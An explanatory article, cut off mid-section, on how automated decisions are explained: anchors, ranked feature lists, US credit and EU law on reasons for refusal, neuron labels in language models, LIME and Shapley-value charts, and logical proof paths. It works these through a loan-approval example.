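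The choice also depends on which cases are used to calculate precision. In the sample of 100 decisions that made the tree-learning program put income first, the bank refused 41 of the 45 people with no income, so "no income" has a precision of 91% and a coverage of 45%. "High debt" has a precision of 100% but a coverage of only 36%. With a threshold of 90%, Anchors would explain C's refusal by "no income", although the program approved four people in the sample who had no income.

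Marques-Silva reports checks of how often this happens on larger systems. Researchers ran Anchors on boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small trees, and used a logic program to search for exceptions to each anchor. They found exceptions to 80.5% of the anchors on a dataset about adults' incomes and 99.7% on a German credit dataset, but only 3.0% on a lending dataset.

These percentages make Anchors look worse than it probably is in practice. A single exception made an anchor count as incorrect, even if the anchor held in 99% of cases. The check also treated every combination of feature values as possible, including combinations no real person could have. Marques-Silva acknowledges this and notes that results were less negative on average when researchers accounted for which combinations are realistic. However, the original Anchors paper described an anchor as a rule under which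 changes to the other features "do not matter", and readers who take that literally will be wrong whenever there is an exception. An anchor seems acceptable if the reader also sees its precision and knows which cases it covers.

### Different methods, different lists

Krishna and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists, 84% of whom had seen explanation methods disagree in their daily work. They then compared six popular methods on four datasets, measuring, among other things, what share of the top features two methods had in common and what share also appeared in the same position. The methods often disagreed, and practitioners mostly resolved the disagreements with rules of thumb, such as trusting a favourite method.

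Two methods can rank features differently without either being faulty. Consider the same 100 loan decisions, and suppose that 20 of the 50 people with low debt and an income also had a guarantor. One method might rank features by how well each predicts the decisions on its own. Income comes first, for the same reason that the tree-learning program put it at the root. Another method might rank features by how many decisions would change if that feature alone were different. Reversing income would change 40 decisions, but reversing debt would change at least 59, so debt comes first. Both lists are accurate, but they measure different things, and a reader who asks what mattered most could mean either.

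Lists that rank features by Shapley values, a popular scoring method, can be harder to defend. Marques-Silva constructs a system with four features in which the top-ranked feature appears in no sufficient reason for the decision.

In *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) penalised a neural network during training when two explanation methods gave different results for it. The methods then agreed more, but the network became somewhat less accurate. This could help users who would otherwise receive conflicting lists, but two methods can agree and both be misleading. It may be better to write the question each list answers at the top, for example "Which features, if changed, would most often change the decision?"

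### Names that readers understand

A faithful list is of little use to someone who doesn't know what its feature names mean. In *Integrating Feature Understandability into Feature Selection for Human-Centred Tabular Explanations*, Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026) tried to address this before training the model. They asked people to rate how well they understood each feature in two datasets, one for predicting which customers would leave a telephone company and one for predicting who smokes. For each dataset they trained one model on the five most informative features, and another on the five most understandable features from a shortlist of informative ones. For smoking, the more understandable set had age and weight in place of two laboratory measurements, "Gtp" and "serum creatinine".

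The change altered balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy for the two outcomes, by no more than 0.2 percentage points on either dataset. Each prediction from each model came with a sentence listing the features that supported it, in order of importance, and then any that counted against it.

Sixty people compared the two models' explanations side by side, and they found the one with the more understandable features easier to understand about 65% of the time for the telephone data and 72% for the medical data. Another 59 people rated the explanations one at a time, and their ratings did not differ significantly, with gaps of about 1.0 and 0.1 points on a scale from 10 to 50. Rossberg and colleagues did not test whether anyone could predict the model better, so the study is evidence of a preference for familiar names but does not establish how much they help.

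The advantage of their approach is that the model really uses the features on the list. If a bank kept its old model and only replaced "Gtp" with "health" on the list, the list would be easier to read but less faithful to the model.

### Lists of reasons in US law

Many people see an automated decision explained as a list of reasons for a refusal. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require lenders that refuse credit to give the applicant the specific principal reasons, or to say that the applicant may ask for them. Telling applicants that they did not reach the required score is too vague. According to the regulation's official commentary, giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help.

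The commentary doesn't require a lender to explain how or why a feature counted against the applicant. For example, a lender can give "length of residence" as a reason without saying that the period was too short. A notice to C that reads "debt, income, guarantor" could therefore satisfy the rule and still leave C unable to tell what to change. The commentary also lets lenders choose how to pick the reasons. A lender may look for the features on which the applicant scored furthest below people who only just passed, or furthest below all applicants. The two methods can produce different lists for the same person.

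The law is stricter about whether the reasons are true. CDIA, a trade association for the consumer data industry, quotes the commentary's requirement that lenders disclose the actual reasons even if their connection to creditworthiness "may not be clear to the applicant". In AI explanation terms, lenders must give applicants a faithful list, even if another would be more plausible.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, applied this to AI in its *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022). According to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2023), lenders may not use "black box" models that prevent them from identifying the specific reasons for a refusal. A second CFPB circular (2023) covered the regulation's sample form, which lists 23 common reasons and one open-ended one, according to JD Supra. Lenders may not rely on the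 form's reasons if these don't accurately describe why they refused the applicant.

In May 2025 the CFPB withdrew 67 guidance documents, including the 2022 circular. The SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025) explains that the agency did not want anyone to enforce them while it reviewed its guidance, and that the withdrawals were not necessarily final. The act and Regulation B remained in force, so lenders still had to give specific and accurate reasons, but they no longer had the agency's statement of what this means for complex models. In June 2026 the CFPB was preparing to revise its equal-credit rules, according to Lee's *CFPB rescinds 2020 advisory opinion affecting SPCP offerings* (2026), which covers special lending programmes rather than refusal notices.

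Other regulators took up the subject in late 2026. PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) reports a Federal Reserve warning that rent and employment records can act as proxies for unfair lending. A notice listing "rental history" would then be accurate, but the applicant would not learn what the feature stood in for. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, gave its examiners a framework for reviewing AI. The campaign group Better Markets objected that it ignored fair-lending risks when algorithms refuse credit without clear reasons, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026).

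Colorado will require a different kind of list from 1 January 2027. According to *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026), banks will have to disclose that they used AI, show customers all the data it used to refuse a loan, and let them correct mistakes. This would help an applicant whose records wrongly show a high debt. But in the bank example, the list would contain the same three features for every applicant, so it wouldn't show why the program refused C.

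### Intelligible explanations in EU law

The Court of Justice of the European Union considered what counts as an explanation in case C-203/22, decided on 27 February 2025. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria found the customer's credit inadequate. The General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions.

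The court held that the customer had a right to know which procedure and principles the firm had actually applied to the customer's data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. By this standard, a faithful 40-step path through a decision tree would probably fail. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell people how far different data would have changed the result. C could be told, "With low debt and a guarantor, we would have approved the loan." That sentence is hardly longer than the list "debt, income, guarantor", and C can use it to qualify for a loan.

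A firm that considers the information a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the firm's interests against the person's.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also gives people a right to an explanation when a decision significantly affects them and an organisation based it on certain high-risk AI systems, such as those that assess creditworthiness. The organisation must give a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The Act does not require the explanation to be a list or take any other particular form.

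Under the Act as adopted in 2024, Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the chapter on high-risk systems, until December 2027 at the latest for credit assessment. The proposal would not postpone Article 86, which is in another chapter. But the chapter it would postpone contains the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, so delaying those rules could make the right in Article 86 hard to use in the meantime.

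### Features inside a neural network

The features on a refusal notice are inputs, such as debt. Researchers also list features they find inside neural networks, which compute with many small units called neurons. A neuron produces a number, its activation, for each piece of text it processes. Researchers say the neuron fires when the number is far from zero. A label is a short description of what the neuron does, such as "mentions of steady income".

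For years most researchers thought that labelling single neurons was hopeless, because a neuron often seemed to respond to unrelated things. A famous one in an image model fired for both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata disputes this view in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay published in October 2026. Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately and estimates that, in the language model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of these halves have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

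The 90% figure depends on what counts as one job. During training, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy" as well, and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw the neuron only after training might count two unrelated jobs. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and says the exact percentage changes with the thresholds.

Researchers can test a label by using it to predict when the neuron fires. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write descriptions of neurons in a related model. Another model then used these descriptions to judge whether a neuron would fire in a passage, and was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text. This comparison is easy, because the label "steady income" would separate payslips from recipes even if the neuron fired for any mention of money. In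 a harder test, the researchers switched neurons off and replaced their activity with activity simulated from the descriptions. For strong activations, this repaired 73% of the repairable damage.

A label based on when a neuron fires may still be wrong about what the neuron contributes to the output. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that pushes the model towards the word "John" both when the text is about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it is about the author of the fourth Gospel. The automated description of when this neuron fires doesn't mention John. The neuron seems to mix hacking with the Bible when judged by its inputs, but it contributes the same thing to the output in both cases. In the cases that Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two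 unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

Even a correct label for a neuron's contribution doesn't establish that a particular output depended on it, since other neurons may outweigh it or make the same contribution. To find out, researchers have to switch the neuron off and see whether the output changes. A change shows that the output depended on the neuron, but the lack of one is harder to interpret. Suppose a neural network follows the loan rule and one neuron carries the information about income. Switching it off would not affect the decision for A, who also has a guarantor, but it would change the decision from approval to refusal for an applicant with low debt, an income and no guarantor. An analyst who tested only A might wrongly conclude that the network doesn't use income.

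Shone and Dunlap found that making a language model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although most of the neurons involved represent concepts related to the fact. A list of one or two labelled neurons can therefore be accurate and still leave out most of what produced the answer.

Complete lists may also be too long to read. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 models needed for each piece of text to keep their predictions almost unchanged. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. A larger model might have clearer labels, but accounting for one of its outputs would mean reading more of them.

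The absence of a label is even weaker evidence. If a bank's network refuses everyone from one postcode but no neuron on the analyst's list is labelled "postcode", the information may be spread over several neurons or carried by one that the analyst labelled from other examples. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) points out that one purpose of this research is to anticipate harmful behaviour that nobody has seen yet. Labels that fit the text researchers tested them on may not cover the unusual inputs that trigger such behaviour.

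Labels can be useful without being complete explanations. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) chose neurons partly by their descriptions and used those neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than keyword searches but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They also helped an auditor find behaviours that researchers had hidden in models. In such an audit, a label only has to suggest where to look, because the auditor can then test the model's behaviour directly.

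## Bar charts of feature contributions

In a bar chart of feature contributions, the length of each bar shows how much a feature counted, and its direction shows whether the feature raised or lowered the output. The ranked list "debt, income, guarantor" gives only the order, so debt could have counted slightly more than income or ten times as much. In an example from *Why Should I Trust You?* by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), a system predicts that a patient has flu. Sneezing and a headache count towards the prediction, and the absence of fatigue counts against it.

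The bar values usually come from LIME or SHAP. The two methods can produce charts that look the same, but the bars measure different things.

### LIME

Ribeiro and colleagues based LIME on the idea that a complicated system may behave simply near a single case, much as a short stretch of a curve looks straight. To explain one output, LIME takes these steps:

1. It describes the case as a set of pieces that can be present or absent, such as the words in a document.
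2. It creates variations of the case by removing pieces at random.
3. It runs the system on each variation.
4. It gives each variation a weight, which is smaller the more the variation differs from the original case.
5. It fits a linear model to the outputs, usually with a limit on the number of features. The coefficients of this model are the bars.

The linear model g is the one that makes this sum as small as possible:

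Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))²

Here f(z) is the system's output on variation z, and π(z) is the weight from step 4. Ribeiro and colleagues use π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance between z and the original case. The user chooses σ, which sets the width of the neighbourhood.

This choice can change the explanation. Suppose applicant A has low debt, an income and a guarantor, and count approval as 1 and refusal as 0. The three features have only eight combinations, so LIME could try them all. If it weights them equally, the best linear model is −1/4 + (3/4) × low debt + (1/4) × income + (1/4) × guarantor. If a narrower neighbourhood includes only A and the three applicants who differ from A in one feature, the bars become 1 for low debt and 0 for the other two. A would then conclude that having an income and a guarantor made no difference. Each model is the best linear fit for its neighbourhood,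 and nothing in the loan rule favours one width over the other.

With more features, LIME can't try every combination, so its bars also depend on which variations it randomly draws. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) argues that users should not overlook this uncertainty. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a system may also be highly nonlinear even near the case being explained, and that the pieces LIME scores may be unable to explain the system's output. For example, no set of image patches can explain a system that labels every sepia photograph "retro". They suggest measuring how well the linear model fits and showing users the result.

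Even a rough chart can reveal a serious fault. Ribeiro and colleagues explained a system that sorted online posts into "Christianity" and "atheism" with 94% accuracy on new examples. In the chart for one post, the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re" had long bars, although they have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism. The system had learned a quirk of the dataset that its high accuracy did not reveal.

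### Shapley values

In 1953 Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide what a team earns among its members. A member's Shapley value is the average amount they add over all the orders in which the team could assemble. Others had already applied this idea to machine learning when Lundberg and Lee (2017) built their method SHAP on it in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. SHAP treats the features as the team and the model's output as what they earn.

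The calculation begins with the base value, which is the output that an observer would expect before learning anything about the applicant. The observer then learns the features one at a time, and the expected output changes at each step. If v(S) is the expected output when the observer knows only the features in the set S, and there are n features, the Shapley value of feature i is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

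The sum covers every set S of features that doesn't contain i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly those in S come before i.

To calculate A's values, we need to know what other applicants are like. Suppose that each feature is present with probability one half, independently of the others. The eight kinds of applicant are then equally common. The program approves three of them, so the base value is 3/8. The table shows how much each feature adds in each order:

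| Order of learning | Low debt | Steady income | Guarantor |
|---|---|---|---|
| debt, income, guarantor | 3/8 | 1/4 | 0 |
| debt, guarantor, income | 3/8 | 0 | 1/4 |
| income, debt, guarantor | 1/2 | 1/8 | 0 |
| income, guarantor, debt | 1/2 | 1/8 | 0 |
| guarantor, debt, income | 1/2 | 0 | 1/8 |
| guarantor, income, debt | 1/2 | 0 | 1/8 |
| **Average** | **11/24** | **1/12** | **1/12** |

In the top row, learning that A has low debt raises the chance of approval from 3/8 to 3/4. Learning about the income raises it to 1, and the guarantor has nothing left to add. The averages in the bottom row are the bars in A's chart, where each block stands for 1/24:

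```
Base value       9/24
Low debt       +11/24  ███████████
Steady income   +2/24  ██
Guarantor       +2/24  ██
Output          24/24
```

The base value and the bars add up to the output, a property called additivity that Shapley values always have. Lundberg and Lee also wanted consistency, which means that if a system changes so that a feature adds at least as much as before in every combination, its bar must not shrink. They argued from results in game theory that Shapley values are the only additive bars that are consistent and give nothing to missing features. But the formula printed in their theorem has the wrong weights. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) gives an example in which the printed formula produces a total of 1 for an output of 2. The standard formula above gives the correct total.

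Lundberg and Lee showed that LIME's fitting procedure can also produce Shapley values, given the right weights. For A, the linear model has to match the base value when the observer knows no features and the output when the observer knows all three, and it must give equal weight to the six combinations in between. This removes the need to choose a width. But Shapley values only divide an output among the features, and a reader may instead want to know, for example, what would happen without the guarantor.

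### Two systems with the same chart

The program would still approve A's loan if A lost either the guarantor or the income, but would refuse it if A lost both, even though their two bars together make up only 1/6 of the output. A might misread the guarantor's bar of 1/12 to mean that losing the guarantor would hurt the application a little.

Now suppose another bank gives each applicant a score:

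score = −1/4 + (11/12) × low debt + (1/6) × income + (1/6) × guarantor

A scores 1, and the average score is 3/8. For a linear score with independent features, each bar is the feature's weight multiplied by the difference between the applicant's value and the average value. A has a value of 1 for every feature and the averages are 1/2, so the bars are half the weights, or 11/24, 1/12 and 1/12. A therefore receives exactly the same chart from both banks, but the banks respond differently to changes:

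| Change to A | Output of the loan rule | Score at the other bank |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 1 |
| loses guarantor | 1 | 5/6 |
| loses income | 1 | 5/6 |
| loses both | 0 | 2/3 |
| debt becomes high | 0 | 1/12 |

If the other bank lends only to people who score at least 0.9, A needs the guarantor there but not at the original bank. The charts are identical, so A couldn't discover this difference from them.

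The calculation uses eight expected outputs, one for each set of features, but the chart shows only a base value and three bars, so many different systems have the same chart. *Nonlinear Axiomatic Attribution for Cooperative Games* (2026) proves that, with three or more features, it is possible to change the values of feature combinations in a way that leaves every Shapley value the same but changes the best order in which to add the features. The paper attributes this problem to linearity, the requirement that each bar for the sum of two systems equal the sum of the corresponding bars for the individual systems.

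C's bars are −5/24 for debt and −1/12 for each of the other features. Like C's ranked list, they don't show whether paying off the debt would be enough.

### Choosing a comparison group

A's bars depend on whom the calculation compares A with. The loan rule and A's application are the same in every row of this table:

| Compared with | Base value | Low debt | Steady income | Guarantor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
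| all eight kinds of applicant equally | 3/8 | 11/24 | 1/12 | 1/12 |
| the four kinds with low debt equally | 3/4 | 0 | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| applicant C | 0 | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |

Low debt has no bar in the middle row because everyone in that group has it. A reader who saw only those bars might think the program ignores debt, even though high debt would lead to a refusal. The comparison may be with a whole population or with a single invented person. *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension* (Rago, Palfi and colleagues, 2024), for example, explained predictions of cancer risk by comparing each patient with a healthy 40-year-old non-smoker of the same sex. No comparison is right for every purpose, but readers can't properly interpret a chart without knowing which comparison it uses.

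### Features that go together

The assumption that features are independent is also rarely true. Suppose the bank records whether applicants own a home, and the homeowners are exactly the applicants with low debt. The loan program does not use home ownership, but an observer who learns that A owns a home can work out that A has low debt, and so thinks approval more likely.

Lundberg and Lee define SHAP values by what an observer would expect in this way. Home ownership and low debt then get bars of 7/32 each, and income and the guarantor get 3/32 each, so the program appears to use home ownership as much as debt. Lundberg and Lee also describe a shortcut that treats the features as independent. It gives home ownership no bar, and the others return to 11/24 for low debt and 1/12 each for income and the guarantor. These bars better describe what the program uses, but the shortcut runs the system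 on combinations that never occur, such as homeowners with high debt, and a complex system may behave strangely on those.

Correlated features cause a different problem when a bank retrains its system. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, studied charts of each feature's average importance over many cases. If two features carry nearly the same information, a learning program may rely mainly on either one, depending on random choices during training. In their example, a credit model uses income and the ratio of debt to income. If the model were trained 20 times on the same data, income could rank first about half the time and the debt ratio the other half. They found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets.

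They proved that when features are correlated in this way, no ranking can reflect each model accurately, stay the same after retraining and also put every feature in a definite order. Two equally good models can rely on the features in opposite orders, so a ranking that is accurate for both has to change. Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging over at least 25 models and reporting a tie when the features are interchangeable. This helps a researcher who wants to know which features matter in general, but not an applicant refused by one particular model, who needs the reasons for that model's decision even if retraining would have produced different ones.

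Developers can also deliberately manipulate a system's attributions to hide its use of a forbidden feature, so a chart that shows little contribution from that feature doesn't prove that the system ignores it.

### Using the bars to decide what to change

People often use these charts to work out what would change an output. In a study of clinical trials, researchers took a Shapley value close to zero to mean that an entry requirement had no effect on patients' survival. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) quote this example in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* and prove that such conclusions can be as unreliable as guesses.

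Their theorems apply to any method that is complete and linear. A method is complete if the bars add up to the difference between the output and the average output. It is linear in their sense if each feature gets the bar its own function would give it alone, whenever the system is a sum of separate functions of each feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. Integrated Gradients adds up a model's sensitivity to each feature along a path from a baseline to the case.

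Even when a system has only one feature, the feature's bar does not show how a small change in it would affect the score. Suppose a bank scores people by income alone, and an applicant who earns 50,000 scores 0.6 when the average score is 0.5. Completeness requires the income bar to be +0.1. The applicant wants to know whether a small pay rise would improve the score. The +0.1 bar is compatible with either answer, because the score could rise or fall just above 50,000 and the average could still be 0.5 if the scores at other incomes made up the difference. The bar depends on how the system treats people with very different incomes, which is irrelevant to the applicant's question.

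Bilodeau and colleagues generalise this. For any way in which the output might respond to small changes in a feature, and for any length of bar, there is a system that responds in that way and gives the feature that bar. Now imagine someone who uses the bars to judge whether raising a feature would raise or lower the output. Let the sensitivity of this person's method be its lowest chance of being right among systems where the output rises, and the specificity its lowest chance among systems where the output falls. The theorem states that:

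sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

Tossing a coin, without looking at the chart, gives 1/2 + 1/2 = 1.

The theorem assumes that the feature varies continuously, that the comparison group includes cases outside the neighbourhood of interest, and that the system could be any of a rich class of models, such as neural networks. It doesn't cover the loan rule, which has only yes-or-no features, although the two banks with the same chart illustrate a similar failure. It also doesn't cover linear models. A reader who knows that a model is linear, and knows the applicant's value and the average, can calculate the weight from the bar.

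Bilodeau and colleagues offer two kinds of evidence that this problem is not limited to the worst case. They analysed a simple family of curves and found that the sign of the bar gave the wrong direction for between a quarter and a half of them. They also trained neural networks on five tabular datasets and three image datasets, and tested whether the bars showed which direction of change in a feature would raise the output and whether the output was sensitive to that feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every test. LIME and other methods that use only nearby inputs sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did well on images.

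Shapley values can be accurate and still be a poor guide to action. A's bars accurately divide the difference between 3/8 and 1, but they don't show how changing a feature would affect the decision. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question and then running the system on changed inputs to answer it. They calculate that about 20,000 runs would be enough to check ten features of a model whose output doesn't change too steeply. The check would detect more than 90% of cases in which a 5% change in a feature moves the output by over 1%, with no false alarms. For C, it takes at most seven runs to find that low debt and a guarantor would lead to approval. Software that estimates Shapley values has to run the system many times anyway, so a bank that can produce the chart could usually tell C what to change.

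### Bars for irrelevant features

B has low debt and a guarantor but no income. B's bars are 5/12 for low debt, 7/24 for the guarantor and −1/12 for the missing income. But the missing income is the redundant condition from B's path through the decision tree, and it isn't part of any sufficient reason for the approval. Marques-Silva and Huang call such a feature irrelevant and consider it a fault for it to have a bar at all.

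*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) shows that a relevant feature can have a Shapley value of zero while an irrelevant one has a nonzero value. In *Explainability is NOT a Game*, Marques-Silva and Huang (2023) describe a system with four yes-or-no features. It outputs 1 only when feature 1 is absent and exactly one of the other three is present. When all four are absent, the output is 0. The absence of features 2, 3 and 4 guarantees this, so feature 1 is irrelevant. Yet feature 1 has the longest bar, at about 0.17, while each of the others has −0.12. Learning first that feature 1 is absent doubles the expected output, from 3/16 to 3/8. This increase contributes heavily to feature 1's Shapley value, which is an average over all the orders in which the features can be learned, even though feature 1 makes no difference once the others are known.

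They then checked all 65,534 functions of four yes-or-no features whose output is not constant. In 99.7% of them, an irrelevant feature had a bar for at least one input. In 61.7%, an irrelevant feature had a longer bar than a relevant one for some input, and in 1.9% an irrelevant feature had the longest bar. The problem looks less common if we count individual decisions. An irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one in about 10% of decisions and had the longest bar in about 0.2%. Most of these functions are arbitrary patterns that nobody would build, so neither set of figures estimates how common the problem is in real systems. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) extends the counterexamples to any number of yes-or-no features, so they are not peculiar to tiny systems.

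Marques-Silva and Huang concluded that Shapley values for explainability are "fundamentally flawed". This follows if a bar is supposed to show that the decision depended on a feature, but not if it shows how an observer's expectation changes as they learn each fact, because learning that B has no income does lower the expected output. However, a loan applicant who sees a bar is much more likely to read it as a reason for the decision.

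Later work by the same researchers is less severe. In *Towards trustable SHAP scores*, Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024) attribute the problem to v, the function that assigns an expected output to each set of features, rather than to Shapley's way of averaging. In one of their examples, the output is always 1 when feature 1 is present, and either 1.5 or −0.5, depending on feature 2, when it is absent. For a case with both features, feature 1 alone guarantees the output, but its Shapley value is 0 and feature 2's is 1/4.

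To fix this, they replace the expected output with a test that gives a set of features a value of 1 if it guarantees the decision and 0 if it doesn't. Irrelevant features then always score zero. For B, low debt and the guarantor get 1/2 each, and the missing income gets 0. *The Explanation Game -- Rekindled* (2025) develops such scores further.

The repaired scores are better evidence of which features matter, but they still don't show how the features combine. A and C both get 2/3 for debt and 1/6 each for income and the guarantor. Yet if only the debt changed, A would lose the loan but C still wouldn't get one.

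### What readers take from the charts

In *Evaluating the utility of feature importance visualizations in SHAP*, Collaris, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested three common ways of drawing Shapley values. A plain bar chart shows the bars side by side. A waterfall plot starts each bar where the previous one ended, so the reader can follow the sum from the base value to the output. A force plot puts all the bars on one line, with positive and negative contributions pushing against each other. The charts explained a model's predictions of Boston house prices from 12 features, such as the crime rate and the number of rooms.

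They ran two experiments with 546 participants in total, all recruited online and all with at least a bachelor's degree. Each participant used two of the three kinds of chart and answered nine questions about each. The basic questions were about which features were most important. Others were about the direction of a feature's effect or additivity, such as the combined effect of two features.

People did equally well with bar charts and waterfall plots, even though the waterfall plot is designed to show additivity. Force plots seemed worse. The difference was clear in the initial experiment, especially for the chart people saw first, but less so in the follow-up, which used redesigned waterfall and force plots. The redesigns did not improve results overall. Self-reported skill with charts made little difference, and people who said they knew more about AI did slightly worse. Collaris and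 colleagues tentatively recommend the plain bar chart because it is simpler.

The type of question mattered much more than the type of chart. In the statistical model of the initial experiment, a typical participant with a bar chart had about an 87% chance of answering a basic question correctly, compared with about 44% for questions about direction and 49% for questions about additivity. Part of the gap may come from the format of the questions, since some of the harder ones required people to select several correct answers. Even so, many participants could do little more than pick out the longest bars, although they were well educated and had the chart in front of them.

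One question was what would happen to the predicted price if a certain feature increased. The correct answer was "You cannot tell", for the reasons that Bilodeau and colleagues give, but 91% of participants expected the prediction to rise or fall. Collaris and colleagues suspect that people relied on common sense, for example that more crime makes houses cheaper, and so confused real-world causes with how the model works.

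This confusion can lead to bad decisions. Suppose the crime rate has a long negative bar for one house. The bar shows that the house's recorded crime rate lowers the model's prediction relative to the comparison group. Entering a slightly lower crime rate might not raise the prediction, since the model may not respond to small changes in that range. Even if the prediction did rise, reducing crime might not make the house more valuable. The model might use crime only because it tends to go with something else that buyers dislike, such as a long journey to work. A council that wanted to raise property values would need evidence about the effects of reducing crime, which a chart of the model's features cannot provide.

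Readers may be satisfied with a chart they don't fully understand. In *Explaining AI Without Code*, Abarca, Carvallo and colleagues (2026) gave ten novices and ten machine learning experts a tool that combined SHAP with two other methods. The novices tended to trust the system more and rate the explanations higher, while the experts were more critical of missing details. The study was small and the difference in ratings was not statistically significant, so it is only weak evidence that people who are less able to check an explanation are more impressed by it.

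### Charts against text

Rago and colleagues compared charts with text as explanations of QCancer, an algorithm that estimates a patient's risk of cancer. Ninety-four members of the public and 69 medical students read about fictitious patients. One patient was a 65-year-old heavy smoker with difficulty swallowing, for whom the algorithm estimated a 31.9% risk of stomach or oesophageal cancer.

Everyone saw SHAP charts. Half also saw charts made by a simpler method, Occlusion-1, and the other half also saw Occlusion-1 results as text. Occlusion-1 changes one feature to its value in the healthy comparison patient, leaves the rest alone and records how much the risk changes. The text for the smoker said that difficulty swallowing raised the risk by 30.8 percentage points and that being 65 instead of 40 raised it by 28.7. These numbers have a clear meaning, but they don't add up to the risk.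 The six effects in the explanation total about 108 points, because changing any one of several features would have lowered the risk a lot.

Both groups felt they understood the text better than the SHAP charts. On a scale from 0 to 10, the public gave the text an average of 6.55 and the charts 5.62, and the medical students gave them 6.73 and 6.18. The text and the charts differed in method as well as format, so this comparison can't establish that text is clearer than a chart. When Rago and colleagues compared text and charts for Occlusion-1 alone, the public found the text easier to understand, but there was no significant difference among the medical students. They made no text version of SHAP because they could not see how to put its averages over combinations of features into words that most people would follow.

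Participants also had to choose the correct description of what the percentages meant from four options, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. Only the medical students did reliably better than chance, and only for Occlusion-1, where their estimated probability of choosing correctly was about 39%. Neither group did reliably better than chance on the SHAP charts, although both had rated their understanding of those charts above the middle of the scale.

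## Proof paths in rule-based and logical systems

A proof path shows which rules the system applied to an applicant's details and how each conclusion led to the next. Unlike a bar chart, it includes the rule that combines the features.

Proof paths come from logic. A fact is a statement the system takes as given, such as "B has a guarantor". A rule has the form "conclusion if conditions". A derivation is a list of statements, each of which is either a fact or the conclusion of a rule whose conditions appear earlier in the list. A proof tree is a diagram of the same steps, with the final conclusion at the top, the conditions for each conclusion below it, and the facts at the bottom. Unlike a decision tree, where every applicant follows a single path, a proof tree covers one conclusion about one applicant, and all of its branches must hold.

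The loan rule becomes three rules:

```
R1: backing if steady income
R2: backing if guarantor
R3: approve if low debt and backing
```

A has low debt, an income and a guarantor, so there are two proofs that the program should approve A:

```
approve                  (R3)
├── low debt             (fact)
└── backing              (R1)
    └── steady income    (fact)

approve                  (R3)
├── low debt             (fact)
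└── backing              (R2)
    └── guarantor        (fact)
```

B has no income, so only the second proof works for B. That proof doesn't include B's missing income, although it appears on B's path through both decision trees and has a bar in B's chart. The facts at the bottom of the proof, low debt and a guarantor, are B's sufficient reason.

When no rule contains "not", extra facts can never undo a conclusion, so the facts at the bottom of a proof always guarantee its conclusion. Some of those facts can still be unnecessary. For example, if the bank added the rule "backing if steady income and guarantor", A would have a third proof that used all three facts.

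A single proof also leaves out the alternatives. Many programs stop once they find one proof, so the bank's program might show A only the first. A would learn that low debt and an income were enough, but might wrongly conclude that losing the income would lead to a refusal. A needs both proofs, or an and-or graph that contains them, to see the "or" in the loan rule.

Whoever wrote the rules introduced the term "backing", which is not one of the three features. They could instead have written "approve if low debt and steady income" and "approve if low debt and guarantor". The program would make the same decisions, but its proofs would be one step shorter. As with the two decision trees, a proof is faithful to the program's steps only if it uses the rules that the program runs.

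### Refusals

C has high debt, no income and no guarantor. None of the three rules has "refuse" as its conclusion, so there is no proof of C's refusal. The program refuses C because it can't derive an approval, a principle that logicians call negation as failure. To explain the refusal, someone has to show that every attempt at a proof fails:

```
approve: only R3 could give this, and it needs both
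├── low debt: not among the facts
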